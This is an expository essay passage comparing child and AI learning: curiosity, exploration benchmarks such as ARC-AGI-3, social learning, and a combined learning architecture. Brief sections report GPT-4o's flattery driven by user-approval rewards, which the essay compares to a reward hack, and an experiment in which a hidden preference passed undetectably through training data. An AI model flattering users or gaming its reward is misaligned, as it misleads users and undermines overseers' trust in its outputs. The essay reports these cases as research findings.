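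The researchers then calculated how much entropy, information gain and empowerment each player had achieved. They measured information gain with a simple count, in which trying an action in a given situation for the $N$th time adds $\log(1+N) - \log N$. The first try adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the tenth 0.10. Among adults, all three rose with progress in the game. Among children, only entropy and empowerment did. Children tried as many different things as adults, but more of what they tried had no effect.

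Lidayan and colleagues suggest that these motives may help drive human exploration, and that agents might do best by pursuing entropy early and empowerment later. The second idea is worth testing, but they didn't train an agent on empowerment because it takes too much computation. The correlations with progress are weaker evidence than they look, because progress raises empowerment whatever the player's goal. For example, a player who makes a pickaxe reaches a milestone and can now also mine coal.

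Comparing agents with people has the same problem as the driving comparison, because the adults knew what axes and trees were and most had played video games. The researchers labelled the objects on the agents' screens to reduce this difference, but an agent still had to discover that axes cut trees.

While they played, children stated a goal, such as "I need meat!", in about 21% of their remarks to themselves, compared with 10% for adults. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who stated more goals tended to reach more milestones (a correlation of 0.80). The sample is tiny, and a child who is doing well may simply have more goals to state. Still, language models can easily state goals in words, unlike the agents in this study.

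### What curiosity adds for a robot

The Crafter agents explored without being assigned tasks. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) tested whether curiosity also helps a robot that is given tasks. Their simulated robot looks like a small truck crane, with two wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a very low-resolution camera. In each episode it heard a command made of a verb, a colour and an object, such as "push left red pillar", and earned a reward if it carried out the command. If it achieved a different goal by accident, a tutor's voice named what it had done.

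The vocabulary allowed 180 commands, but the robots practised only 60. The researchers then tested them on the other 120, so a robot could succeed only by recombining words it had learned in other commands. The curious robots received an extra reward for information gain, measured as how much each new sight, touch or remark from the tutor changed the robot's internal description of its situation. Every robot also received a small reward for varied movement.

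After 60,000 rounds of training, the fully curious robots carried out 85.1% of the commands they hadn't practised, and the robots without curiosity carried out 41%. After another 60,000 rounds, the robots without curiosity reached 80.8%. Curiosity therefore roughly halved the experience needed but made little difference to final performance. The researchers conclude that curiosity isn't strictly necessary.

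More practice can replace curiosity, as someone who believes in scale would expect, but only on tasks where an incurious learner occasionally succeeds. The incurious robots sometimes stumbled on the right action and then learned from the reward and the tutor. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent without curiosity almost never reaches the first reward, so doubling its training still gives it almost nothing to learn from.

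Variety mattered at least as much as curiosity in this experiment. When the researchers cut the vocabulary from 17 words to 11, fully curious robots succeeded at only 29% of the commands they hadn't practised, partly because they trained on a third of the smaller set, which was only 16 commands.

### Games with no instructions

Language models enter an unfamiliar environment with far more knowledge than a crane robot does. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, started by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-3 to test how well models explore such environments. It is a set of 135 original puzzle games, 25 public and 110 private.

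The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a square. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on ideas that people grasp very early in life, such as that objects persist and can collide. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

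The developers tested each game on about ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished every level. The claim that humans can solve all of the games is based on this test, so it doesn't mean that every person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that six of ten players finished all seven levels of the game vc33, and one finished none.

The score depends on how few actions the player needs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for a level:

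$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the AI took, and $h$ is the number taken by the median first-time human player who finished that level. Only moves that affect the game count, so thinking does not. Restarts also count, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

Suppose the human baseline for the third level of a five-level game is 40 actions. An agent spends 24 actions finding out what the keys do and then solves the level in 40 more, so it scores $(40/64)^2$, or 39%, for the level. Each level is weighted by its number, so the third is worth 3/15 of the game's total, or 20 points out of 100. The agent gets 7.8 of those points. An agent that took 80 actions would get 5.

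A player who beats the human figure can score up to 115% on a level, which can offset a weaker level. The formula in the technical report would allow 132% because it applies the limit before squaring, but *VISTA* (2026) gives the official scorer's version, which applies the limit afterwards. An agent that completes only four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, for the game.

ARC Prize originally compared models with the second-best human on each level, but later switched to the median, an easier target. Because the median counts only people who finished the level, a score of 100% still means doing better than a typical member of the public, who might get stuck.

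### From half a percent to a hundred

When the benchmark was released, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Verified scores reached 7.78% by July. On September 3, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the 55 private games it uses for commercial models, and 99.9% with different software running the same model. In the 99.9% run, the model needed fewer actions than the median human on almost every level. The technical report defines beating the benchmark as matching human efficiency on games seen for the first time.

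ARC Prize published the results of its 2026 competition on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has now scored 100% with the more favourable software. Competition entries have much tighter limits, running on one graphics chip for nine hours without internet access. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%.

The two September scores differ because of what the software let the model remember. Frontier models reason at length before they answer, and ARC Prize's Standard harness discards that reasoning after each move, except for notes the model chooses to keep. If the model works out that a key rotates the red shape and doesn't write it down, it has to work it out again. That may take more actions, which the squared formula penalizes heavily. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses it when it gets too long.

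| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |

The model scored nearly the same at every effort level when its reasoning was preserved. Without that reasoning, lowering the effort greatly reduced the score and raised the cost, because the model needed more moves.

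OpenAI had found the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when the company retained the model's reasoning and let the software condense long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol then finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also do badly at puzzles, so the low early scores partly measured forgetting rather than a lack of intelligence.

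Other harnesses give the model more help. In *Schema* (2026), the agent discovers a game's rules by writing them as a program. ARC Prize is wary of this kind of help because a strategy that suits one game can easily be useless in another, and it leaves purpose-built harnesses off its official leaderboard. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but it scored 0.0% on bp35 with or without the harness. The tr87 result shows that the model could see the grid well enough to solve at least some games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception matters more than planning in ARC-AGI-3.

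GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without retained reasoning, so much of that gain must come from the model. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening. That could be a general skill, or OpenAI could have trained the model on many similar games. The technical report gives grounds to suspect such training for the older ARC puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour codes in its reasoning when nobody had mentioned them. The private games are meant to differ from the public ones, which makes it harder to prepare a model this way, but training on a wide enough range of invented games might still help.

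*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes competition agents built with an open model and one graphics chip. The agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, and their weights don't change in response to the test games. One entry scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder improved one version with reinforcement learning beforehand, but neither version has a learned exploration policy. The agents explore by reasoning about what they don't know, much like the children with the beads.

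### Curiosity or exploration on request

The ARC-AGI-3 games come with no stated rules or specific objective, but ARC Prize tells the model that it is playing a game and that "Your goal is to win", so the model explores in order to win. The technical report lists goal-setting among the abilities tested and describes it as coming partly from the player's own "intrinsic drive". However, the games require the player to guess the goal that a designer had in mind, which is a different skill from having goals of one's own.

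The scoring even discourages curiosity, because every extra action counts against the player. A child who put off finishing a level to see what the other keys do would lose points. GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore excellent evidence that a model can explore efficiently when it needs information for a task, but not that it would explore without a task.

Antonio Norelli and colleagues at MIT tried that more directly. They left copies of Claude Opus 4.7 alone on a simulated island for 30 hours without a task. The agents, nicknamed Eko, could move an avatar by writing instructions. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes agents that set out to climb the highest point or see how high they could throw a block. One found that throwing and dropping a large rock produced new blocks, and used them to draw hearts, pyramids, its own name and the constellation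 Cassiopeia. Others built temples and drew mandalas, according to Wright's *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (2026).

The MIT researchers argue that this has four hallmarks of play that psychologists have identified in animals, including repeating an activity with variations and pursuing a goal for its own sake. Norelli thinks it suggests a way for machines to learn without demonstrations or rewards.

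The experiment shows that a current model will explore without a specific request, which the benchmark couldn't show. But the model had no intrinsic motivation in the technical sense, because nothing on the island rewarded it for novelty or better predictions. Its weights also stayed the same, so its playfulness came from earlier training. One could similarly say that children's curiosity comes from evolution, but their play changes them permanently, while anything Eko discovered could last only in its input and notes.

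Much of what the agents did could also be explained more simply by the model's training on human writing. One copy invented a version of basketball and a game like "the floor is lava", and both games are common in that writing.

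## Learning from other people

Like Eko, people get most of what they know from other people. But a child learns from particular people who stay in her life and who can see what she is looking at and notice what she has misunderstood, while a language model learns from what people have written and then from strangers' ratings of its answers.

### What children get from others

*Social cognition*, a 2008 review, describes a typical lesson in which a mother makes eye contact with her baby, looks at an object, points to it and names it. Psychologists call this joint attention, meaning that two people attend to the same thing and each knows the other is doing so. It makes words easier to learn. A baby who hears "cup" could take it to mean the cup, its handle, its colour or the milk inside, but she can at least follow her mother's gaze to see where to look. Ishikawa and Itakura (2024) report in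 their review *The development of social learning* that infants use a speaker's gaze in this way before they can talk.

Children also copy people's goals as well as their movements. In 1995 the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff let 18-month-olds watch an adult try, and fail, to pull a toy dumbbell apart. The children tended to pull it apart themselves, although they had never seen anyone succeed. In a task that *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* describes, an experimenter flaps the lid of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a button and says "There!" Children pass if they press the button and leave the lid alone. Robots that learn from human video also need to copy the goal when they can't repeat a person's exact motion.

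A well-known imitation experiment tested whether infants also consider why someone acted as they did. In 2002 György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király had 14-month-olds watch an adult switch on a lamp with her forehead. Most infants copied her if her hands were free, but few did if she was using them to hold a blanket around herself. Gergely's team concluded that the infants had inferred that a woman with free hands must have some good reason to use her forehead.

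Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment with 58 infants and added two conditions. Each infant saw someone touch the lamp with their head three times and then had a minute with the lamp.

| What the infant saw | Infants who copied the head touch |
|---|---|
| Adult's hands free | 10 of 14 |
| Adult's hands holding a blanket | 4 of 14 |
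| Hands holding a blanket, which the infant had seen for five minutes beforehand | 11 of 15 |
| Hands free, with red smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 |

The third row matters most because the adult's hands were just as busy as in the second, so an infant who reasoned about her choice should have ignored the head touch. Beisert and colleagues think the blanket had distracted the infants until they got used to it. The smiley faces tested distraction in the other direction, but the result was inconclusive. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* also found no evidence of rational inference. So one-year-olds copy even an odd method if they notice it, but the evidence that they work out the reasons behind it is weak.

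Gergely and his colleague Gergely Csibra have a theory, called natural pedagogy, of how infants know when to pay attention. Adults who want to teach a baby make eye contact, say her name and speak in a high, varied pitch. On this theory, babies are born ready to take these signals to mean that they are about to be taught something, and to expect the lesson to apply generally. A baby shown how to turn on a lamp would expect to be learning how lamps work, and not only what this woman is doing now. In a study cited in *Social cognition*, infants learned the head touch if the adult had made eye contact first, but hardly any learned it if she hadn't.

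The signals, like anything else that does so, may work simply by grabbing a baby's attention at the right moment. In *Is ostension any more than attention?* (Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues, 2014), 6-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object after she had looked them in the eye or had looked down and shivered, but not after she had only looked down. *The cultural evolution of teaching*, a 2023 paper, also judges the evidence for natural pedagogy unsound. Researchers dispute what babies understand, but it is much less controversial that attention-grabbing signals help them learn.

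Infants are also selective about whom they learn from. Ishikawa and Itakura describe a study in which 8-month-olds saw faces turn towards a place before an animal appeared. Some faces always turned towards the right place and others did so one time in four, and the infants looked longer where the reliable faces had looked. For a learner who starts out undecided, one correct cue makes the odds 4 to 1 that a face is reliable, two make them 16 to 1, and a single wrong cue shows that it is unreliable. But the learner has to remember which face gave each cue. A meta-analysis covering 6,525 children found that those aged 2 to 5 are still selective about whom they learn words from.

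Finally, other people help children with tasks that are just too hard for them. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the range between what a child can do alone and what she can do with help the zone of proximal development. Suppose a task has five steps and a child has a one-in-five chance of getting each right. Her chance of finishing it alone is

$$0.2^5 \approx 0.0003$$

Suppose a girl is learning a task with five steps and has a 20% chance of getting each step right. In 16 attempts, she has about a half a percent chance of completing the task even once. If her father does the first four steps and leaves her the last, her chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts rises to 97%, and he can hand over another step when she is ready. A language model that practises on checked answers learns nothing from a problem if it fails all 16 attempts. Engineers usually respond by giving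 the model easier problems, rather than by helping it with part of the same problem as the father does.

### What models inherit instead

People who had learned from others wrote nearly all of a model's pretraining text, often to teach someone else. Textbooks, recipes and answers on programming forums are products of social learning, so a model gets the results of millions of lessons without having taken part in any.

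A language model has no reliable teacher during pretraining. It is rewarded for predicting the next token whoever wrote the text, so a false sentence counts as much as a true one. The model does learn signs of reliability, because telling a medical journal from an advertisement for a miracle cure helps it predict what comes next. But it learns to continue both, and the developers decide which sources to leave out.

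Human ratings then shape how the model behaves. Companies pay people to compare two of the model's answers to the same question, and train a second network, called a reward model, to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts their choices:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

If answer $a$ scores 2 and answer $b$ scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer $a$ 73% of the time. RL then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained with human feedback to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights.

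A rating, though, carries little social information. It shows which answer people preferred but not why, and training averages the judgments of people who have no relationship with the model. A parent can correct a child's specific mistake, for example by saying "hold it by the handle". Companies also pay people to write good answers for the model to copy, which is closer to teaching, but the writers don't see what that particular model gets wrong.

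Learning from approval is also risky. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. This was the same problem as in the boat race, with users' approval in place of points.

A learner that can't choose its teachers may also absorb things nobody meant to teach. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and trained another copy of the original model on them. Asked for its favourite animal, this copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. Nobody could have spotted the preference for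 owls by reading the numbers, so choosing sources by their content wouldn't have prevented the effect.

### Models that ask questions

Models could in principle learn from a teacher in conversation, but they often answer when they should ask a clarifying question. In 2025 Philippe Laban and colleagues split the instructions for tasks such as writing a program into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Fifteen models did 39% worse on average than when they got all the instructions at once. They guessed the missing details, answered too early and based later answers on their own mistakes.

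Shirley Wu, Michel Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a model called CollabLLM by scoring each reply on how well the rest of a simulated conversation would go, so a good question could score higher than a hasty answer. In a test with 201 people, users were 17.6% more satisfied with it than with the comparison model and spent 10.4% less time.

In *INTERACT*, also published in 2025, a "student" model questioned a "teacher" model about material only the teacher had seen, including song lyrics, film plots and academic papers. Asking questions improved the student's test performance by up to 25%. After about five exchanges, students that had started with nothing caught up with students that had learned from fixed material.

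Models can learn from their peers too. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) formed groups of 24 to 200 copies of a model, repeatedly paired them at random, and rewarded a pair if both picked the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent games, yet whole groups settled on a single name. A committed minority that always used another name could get the rest to adopt it. Conventions spread among people in this way, but it differs from selective trust because the agents were rewarded only for matching, whether or not anyone was right.

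Results from 2026 on teaching by example or advice are mixed. An experienced player's advice at first helped models only a little in Epoch AI's board game, while GPT-6 Astra turned a few demonstrations into reliable skills for a simulated robot. Unlike a demonstration, which contains the whole solution, advice leaves the learner to apply it. A human tutor would also have watched the model lose its cards and pointed out the move responsible.

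None of these experiments followed a model and a teacher for months. The harness could make a start on that, since a model might keep notes that one colleague is usually right about tax law and often wrong about dates. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) propose making social interaction part of training. They argue that developers reverse the human order. Children take turns and recognise other people's intentions before they can talk, and language builds on that, whereas a model learns language first and gets a much shorter interactive stage at the end. The order clearly matters for children, but it may matter less for models, which already do well in conversation without it.

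### Large models as cultural technologies

Alison Gopnik, the psychologist behind the blicket detector, thinks language models are cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, that give people access to what other people know, and that it is a mistake to treat them as individual learners. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers. They don't mean this as a dismissal, since print helped to transform whole societies, but they think large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that scaling won't change this.

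*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) distinguishes imitation, which passes on existing knowledge or skill, from innovation, which produces new knowledge or skill through contact with a changing world. A culture needs innovation to develop skills and imitation to preserve them. Children imitate so faithfully that they copy even steps that obviously do nothing, and this keeps complicated skills intact.

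Yiu and colleagues tested the distinction with everyday tools. Their participants were 42 children aged 3 to 7, 30 adults and five language models. One question asked how to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The teapot works, while the ruler is associated with compasses but is no use for drawing a circle. The imitation version asked which object goes best with a compass, and the correct answer was the ruler. Guessing would score 33%.

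| | Imitation | Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023 version) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The last row fits Gopnik's view best. A model that scores 9% where guessing would score 33% is being drawn to the wrong answer, presumably by the association between rulers and compasses. GPT-4 is a much weaker example. It trailed the children by 9.3 points, but the children trailed the adults by 10.5, and nobody took that gap as evidence that children can't innovate. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) make this point in *Reasoning about Affordances*. Choosing a teapot from a list of three is also a mild form of innovation, and Yiu and colleagues acknowledge that young children find it hard to build a new tool from scratch.

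Gjerde and colleagues then wrote 20 harder problems, each with two tempting wrong answers instead of one. Adults got 88.2% right and GPT-3.5 got 46.7%. GPT-4o got 81.3%, or 86.0% when asked to assess each object before choosing, which was not significantly different from the adults' score. In one problem, the best tool for sweeping a floor without a broom was a wig. GPT-3.5 never chose it in ten attempts, and its answers gave the reason that wigs are for wearing. GPT-4o chose it every time because the hair could act like bristles. With nine objects to choose from, people got 79.1% right and GPT-4o got 71.0%.

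These were models from 2024, and the frontier models of late 2026 are unlikely to do worse. Both GPT models failed one problem even when they assessed each object first. They wouldn't use a ruler to cut a cucumber into cubes because rulers aren't sharp, while 80% of people saw that it would work. Gjerde and colleagues suspect that this is hard to know without having handled such things. Robots have become better at physically using unusual tools. The robot that swept up blocks with a banana is one example, though the researchers had chosen the banana for it.

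### Are new theorems innovation?

The strongest evidence against Gopnik's view now comes from mathematics. Yiu said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation* that models can summarise conventional wisdom but can't expand or improve on it. No library contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem before 2026.

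Gopnik had already answered a milder version of this objection. In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen told her that reasoning models were proving theorems and solving problems he had just made up. She replied that people's writing contains patterns of reasoning as well as facts, and that the models find those patterns and reproduce them in a new context. That is probably a fair description of much of what they do. But if reproducing patterns of reasoning can prove the Riemann hypothesis, it is enough to produce new knowledge, at least in mathematics. Most human mathematicians also work by applying methods they learned from others.

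A better defence is that people did the innovating. Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude, and OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents that worked on Navier–Stokes. Gopnik's view would predict such results from mathematicians using a very good cultural technology. This defence is more convincing for the Riemann hypothesis than for Navier–Stokes, where the agents wrote far more than their directors could have read.

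Gopnik's definition of innovation requires contact with the world. A system that writes proofs can get this from a proof checker, which is outside the model and rejects wrong steps however plausible they sound, so the system tracks the truth. Yiu and colleagues make an exception for reinforcement learning systems, because these act on something and learn from the result. Frontier models now train partly in this way, so the description of them as pure transmitters of text fits the models of 2023 better than those of 2026.

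Gopnik told Cowen that she would be more impressed by models that designed experiments revealing something new about the world, and Cowen replied that they already do this in biology. At a talk reported by the John Templeton Foundation, she said the same of a system that explored the external world by itself and changed what it thought as a result. GPT-6 Astra did part of this when it worked out the rules of the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games. That result also counts against Farrell and colleagues' expectation that large models will be least accurate in entirely new situations. But the games were small digital worlds, and someone else had set the goal.

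In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) was still defending her position in July, before the most striking of these results. The mathematical results refute the broad claim that large models can't innovate, but not the narrower claim about two-year-olds, who look for things to discover in a physical world that has no proof checker and are changed by what they find.

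## Combining the ways of learning in one system

Two-year-olds also mix their ways of learning, watching one moment and trying the next. Some researchers think AI lacks this mixture, and that better curiosity, practice or teaching won't lead to general intelligence while engineers keep them separate. Their argument has three premises:

- People became generally intelligent by learning from several sources together, such as watching, acting, exploring and being taught.
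- Each source supplies something that the others can't.
- Current AI systems don't combine the sources.

Even if all three are true, they show only that a human brain can become intelligent by combining these sources. There may be other ways. The claim that each source is irreplaceable matters most because it would mean that AI needs the combination too. If watching and reading could never teach what acting teaches, for example, any general learner would have to act.

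In 2017 the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues listed what a machine would need to learn and think like a person. They included an early grasp of physical objects and of other people's goals, and the abilities to build causal explanations and to combine old concepts into new ones. These are mostly things inside the learner. The roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer replied that children also choose their own goals, learn from people in person and have bodies whose mechanics reduce the computation they need. Mechanical legs shaped like human ones, for example, can walk down a gentle slope with no computation. Oudeyer added that roboticists had studied curiosity and social learning together, but that nobody had yet integrated the combination with deep learning. Lake's team answered Oudeyer and other commentators in *Ingredients of intelligence*, acknowledging that several commentators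 thought the list incomplete.

### Can one source replace another?

Children learn from many sources, and adults are good at choosing between them. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) describes four experiments in which people could either watch others or find things out for themselves. The researchers modeled people as weighing what they would learn each way. The model's predictions of how people watched others correlated with their actual behavior at 0.90 to 0.95, and simpler models that left out part of this reasoning fitted worse.

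However, people don't seem to need every source. People born blind miss most of what others learn by watching, but they still become generally intelligent. So each source at most makes some kinds of learning easier or better.

Experiments on movement test this more precisely, because researchers can control how much people watch and how much they practise. In *Combining Observation and Physical Practice* (2021), Larssen, Ho and colleagues asked 93 adults to move a cursor to targets while the computer turned the cursor's movement 30 degrees clockwise, so they had to aim 30 degrees the other way. One group made 100 attempts. Another made only 50, alternating five attempts with five videos of a skilled person. The next day these two groups were equally accurate, and more accurate than people who had done all their watching before or after their practice.

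So watching had replaced half of the practice, but it hadn't taught quite the same thing. When the researchers switched the rotation off, people who had only practised kept aiming to one side, even though they knew about the change. People who had done some watching made this error, called an after-effect, less. After-effects suggest that the nervous system has recalibrated itself, whereas watching seems to teach a deliberate strategy. *A systematic review of observational practice for adaptation of reaching movements* covers 18 studies and reports the same pattern, with watching helping much less than practice and producing no after-effects.

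*Mixing it up a little*, from UBC's Motor Skills Lab, reports instead that people who watched for 75% of the time and practised for 25% had larger after-effects than people who only practised. But the watchers were also told to imagine the movement and predict its path, which may have contributed to the difference, as Larssen and colleagues point out about an earlier study with the same result.

Watching can also interfere less with earlier learning than practice does. In Larssen, Ong and Hodges's (2012) *Watch and Learn*, people learned one rotation and then the opposite one. Those who practised both got worse at the first, much as a neural network forgets an old task when it trains on a new one, while those who practised the first and only watched the second learned both.

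Combining watching with practice can improve a skill by more than the sum of their separate gains. *Concurrent observation and physical practice facilitates early closed motor skill learning* (Guo, Long and colleagues, 2026) cites a knot-tying study in which watching alone improved performance by 10%, practice alone by 25%, and the two together by 42%. In the paper's own experiment, 43 students learned Tai Chi, and those who practised while watching did better than those who only watched. No group only practised, so the experiment can't show whether watching helped.

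Acting may help infants understand what others are doing. In *Shifting goals*, infants watched a woman pull a cloth to get a toy at the far end. Those who had become good at pulling cloths themselves tended to see that she wanted the toy, not the cloth. But *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study* found that a similar kind of early practice did not increase infants' later reaching and grasping. For two weeks, three-month-olds wore Velcro mittens that let them pick up blocks before they could grasp.

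Machines provide the clearest case of one way of learning replacing another. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer, the first program to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* from scratch without human data. It took up to 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play at normal speed, while experienced players need about 20 minutes. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 to find diamonds using only recordings, without letting it play the real game. So an agent could learn to find diamonds from either recordings or a great deal of its own experience. But both programs learned to predict the game as well as to earn rewards in it, so neither shows that one way of learning is enough.

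### Systems A, B and M

Dupoux and colleagues propose a design that would combine these ways of learning in one system. *System A* learns by observing. It covers any method that predicts what comes next or finds patterns in what the learner perceives, including the pretraining of language models. It works well with large amounts of data, but it can't choose which data to get next and has trouble telling causes from correlations. *System B* learns by acting towards a goal, as in reinforcement learning. It can discover solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but it needs many attempts and a clear reward.

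System A can help System B in several ways:

- It can compress what the learner sees into a short description. In one study, an agent that learned to summarise Atari screens played as well as one given hand-written descriptions of them.
- It can group small movements into skills. Robots and animated figures have 200 to 300 separate ways of moving, far too many to explore by chance.
- It can act as a world model, so that System B can try out actions in imagination.
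- Its prediction errors can serve as a reward for exploring.

In return, System B collects better data for System A. It can do this deliberately, by turning the learner's head towards whatever System A predicts badly, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Its actions also reveal causes that the learner would miss by only watching.

*System M*, for meta-control, decides which of the other two systems runs, whether that system is learning or just performing, what data it gets and what goal it pursues. It monitors a few simple signals rather than processing images or movements itself. These signals can be internal (confidence or prediction error), bodily (pain or tiredness) or social (a face looking straight at the learner). In response, it connects and disconnects the other parts, including a memory of past events. During sleep, for example, the brain largely shuts off the senses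 and muscles and replays memories, so that the other systems can go on learning.

In current AI, engineers do the job of System M.

Dupoux and colleagues use imitation to show why a learner might need to do this switching itself. In their terms, a child with a toy box that opens only when someone holds down a catch might go through these steps:

1. She tugs at the lid and pushes the sides. System B chooses the movements, and System A learns what each one does. Movements with surprising results are worth repeating.
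2. Nothing opens, and System A's predictions stop improving. System M responds by stopping the attempts and turning her attention to her older sister, who knows how to open it.
3. She watches. System B now only has to keep her eyes on her sister's hands, while System A learns the sequence, catch first and then lid.
4. She works out how to do the same with her own body. She has seen the movement from outside, and her thumb is weaker than her sister's. From her earlier tugging, System A knows roughly what her own hands can do, so she might press the catch with her whole palm.
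5. System M switches her back to trying. The catch slips just as she lifts the lid, so she looks at her sister's hands again, but only at that moment of the sequence.

She knew what to look for the second time because she had tried, and she might never have found the catch without watching. Robot developers often use teleoperation to avoid the fourth step, but then a person has to steer the robot for every new skill.

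Learning from a teacher would work similarly. When System M detects pointing or a direct gaze, it would send System A or B whatever the teacher is showing, and weight the lesson by how much the learner trusts the teacher.

### Building it by simulated evolution

The three systems depend on one another, which makes them hard to start. System A needs data that System B collects, System B needs System A to make sense of what it perceives, and System M needs sensible signals from both. Animals avoid the problem by inheriting a nervous system that already works to some extent. Dupoux and colleagues therefore propose an outer loop that imitates evolution and an inner loop that is one agent's lifetime. Written as a two-level optimisation, it looks like this:

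$$\min_{\phi} \; \mathcal{L}(A_0, \dots, A_K,\; B_0, \dots, B_K)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad (A_0, B_0, M) = \text{Init}(\phi), \qquad (A_{i+1}, B_{i+1}) = \text{Update}(M, A_i, B_i, \text{Env})$$

The settings $\phi$ act as a genome, determining the starting states of Systems A and B, written $A_0$ and $B_0$, and the rules of System M. In the inner loop, the agent lives in an environment, $\text{Env}$, and updates Systems A and B $K$ times. System M has no numbered subscript because it stays the same for the agent's whole life. The function $\mathcal{L}$ scores that life, and the outer loop changes $\phi$ to lower the score. Engineers would write the scoring function and the environments, and the system would learn the rest.

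Optimizing $\phi$ is difficult because the outer loop gets only one score, at the end of each lifetime, whereas a language model gets a correction from every token it predicts. Dupoux and colleagues expect the optimization to take millions of simulated lifetimes.

Suppose the outer loop runs for 1,000 generations of 1,000 agents each, or a million lifetimes. If each lifetime takes one GPU-hour, the total is a million GPU-hours, about ten times what DeepSeek used for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero. A large company could easily afford that. If each lifetime took as much compute as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, the total would be 100 billion GPU-hours, or 114 years on 100,000 GPUs.

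More chips wouldn't solve all of this, because each generation has to wait for the one before it. A simulator running 100 times faster than real life would need 160 hours to simulate a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours, so 1,000 generations in a row would take about 18 years.

Dupoux and colleagues suggest starting with simple environments and gradually making them more varied, which would keep the early lifetimes short. They also say the same principles could apply to less ambitious agents in simpler settings. Developers could save much more by starting Systems A and B from an existing pretrained model and searching only for the rules of System M. The learner would then no longer start like a baby, but the formula doesn't require that.

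### Objections and partial versions

Nobody has built the full design. Dupoux and colleagues call it a blueprint and think that fully autonomous learners with broad abilities are "probably decades away". *TFGN* (2026) describes a way to keep training a language model without it forgetting what it has learned, and presents an extension of that method as the first version of Dupoux and colleagues' framework at the scale of large language models. But the extension covers only Systems A and M, and leaves part of the design for later.

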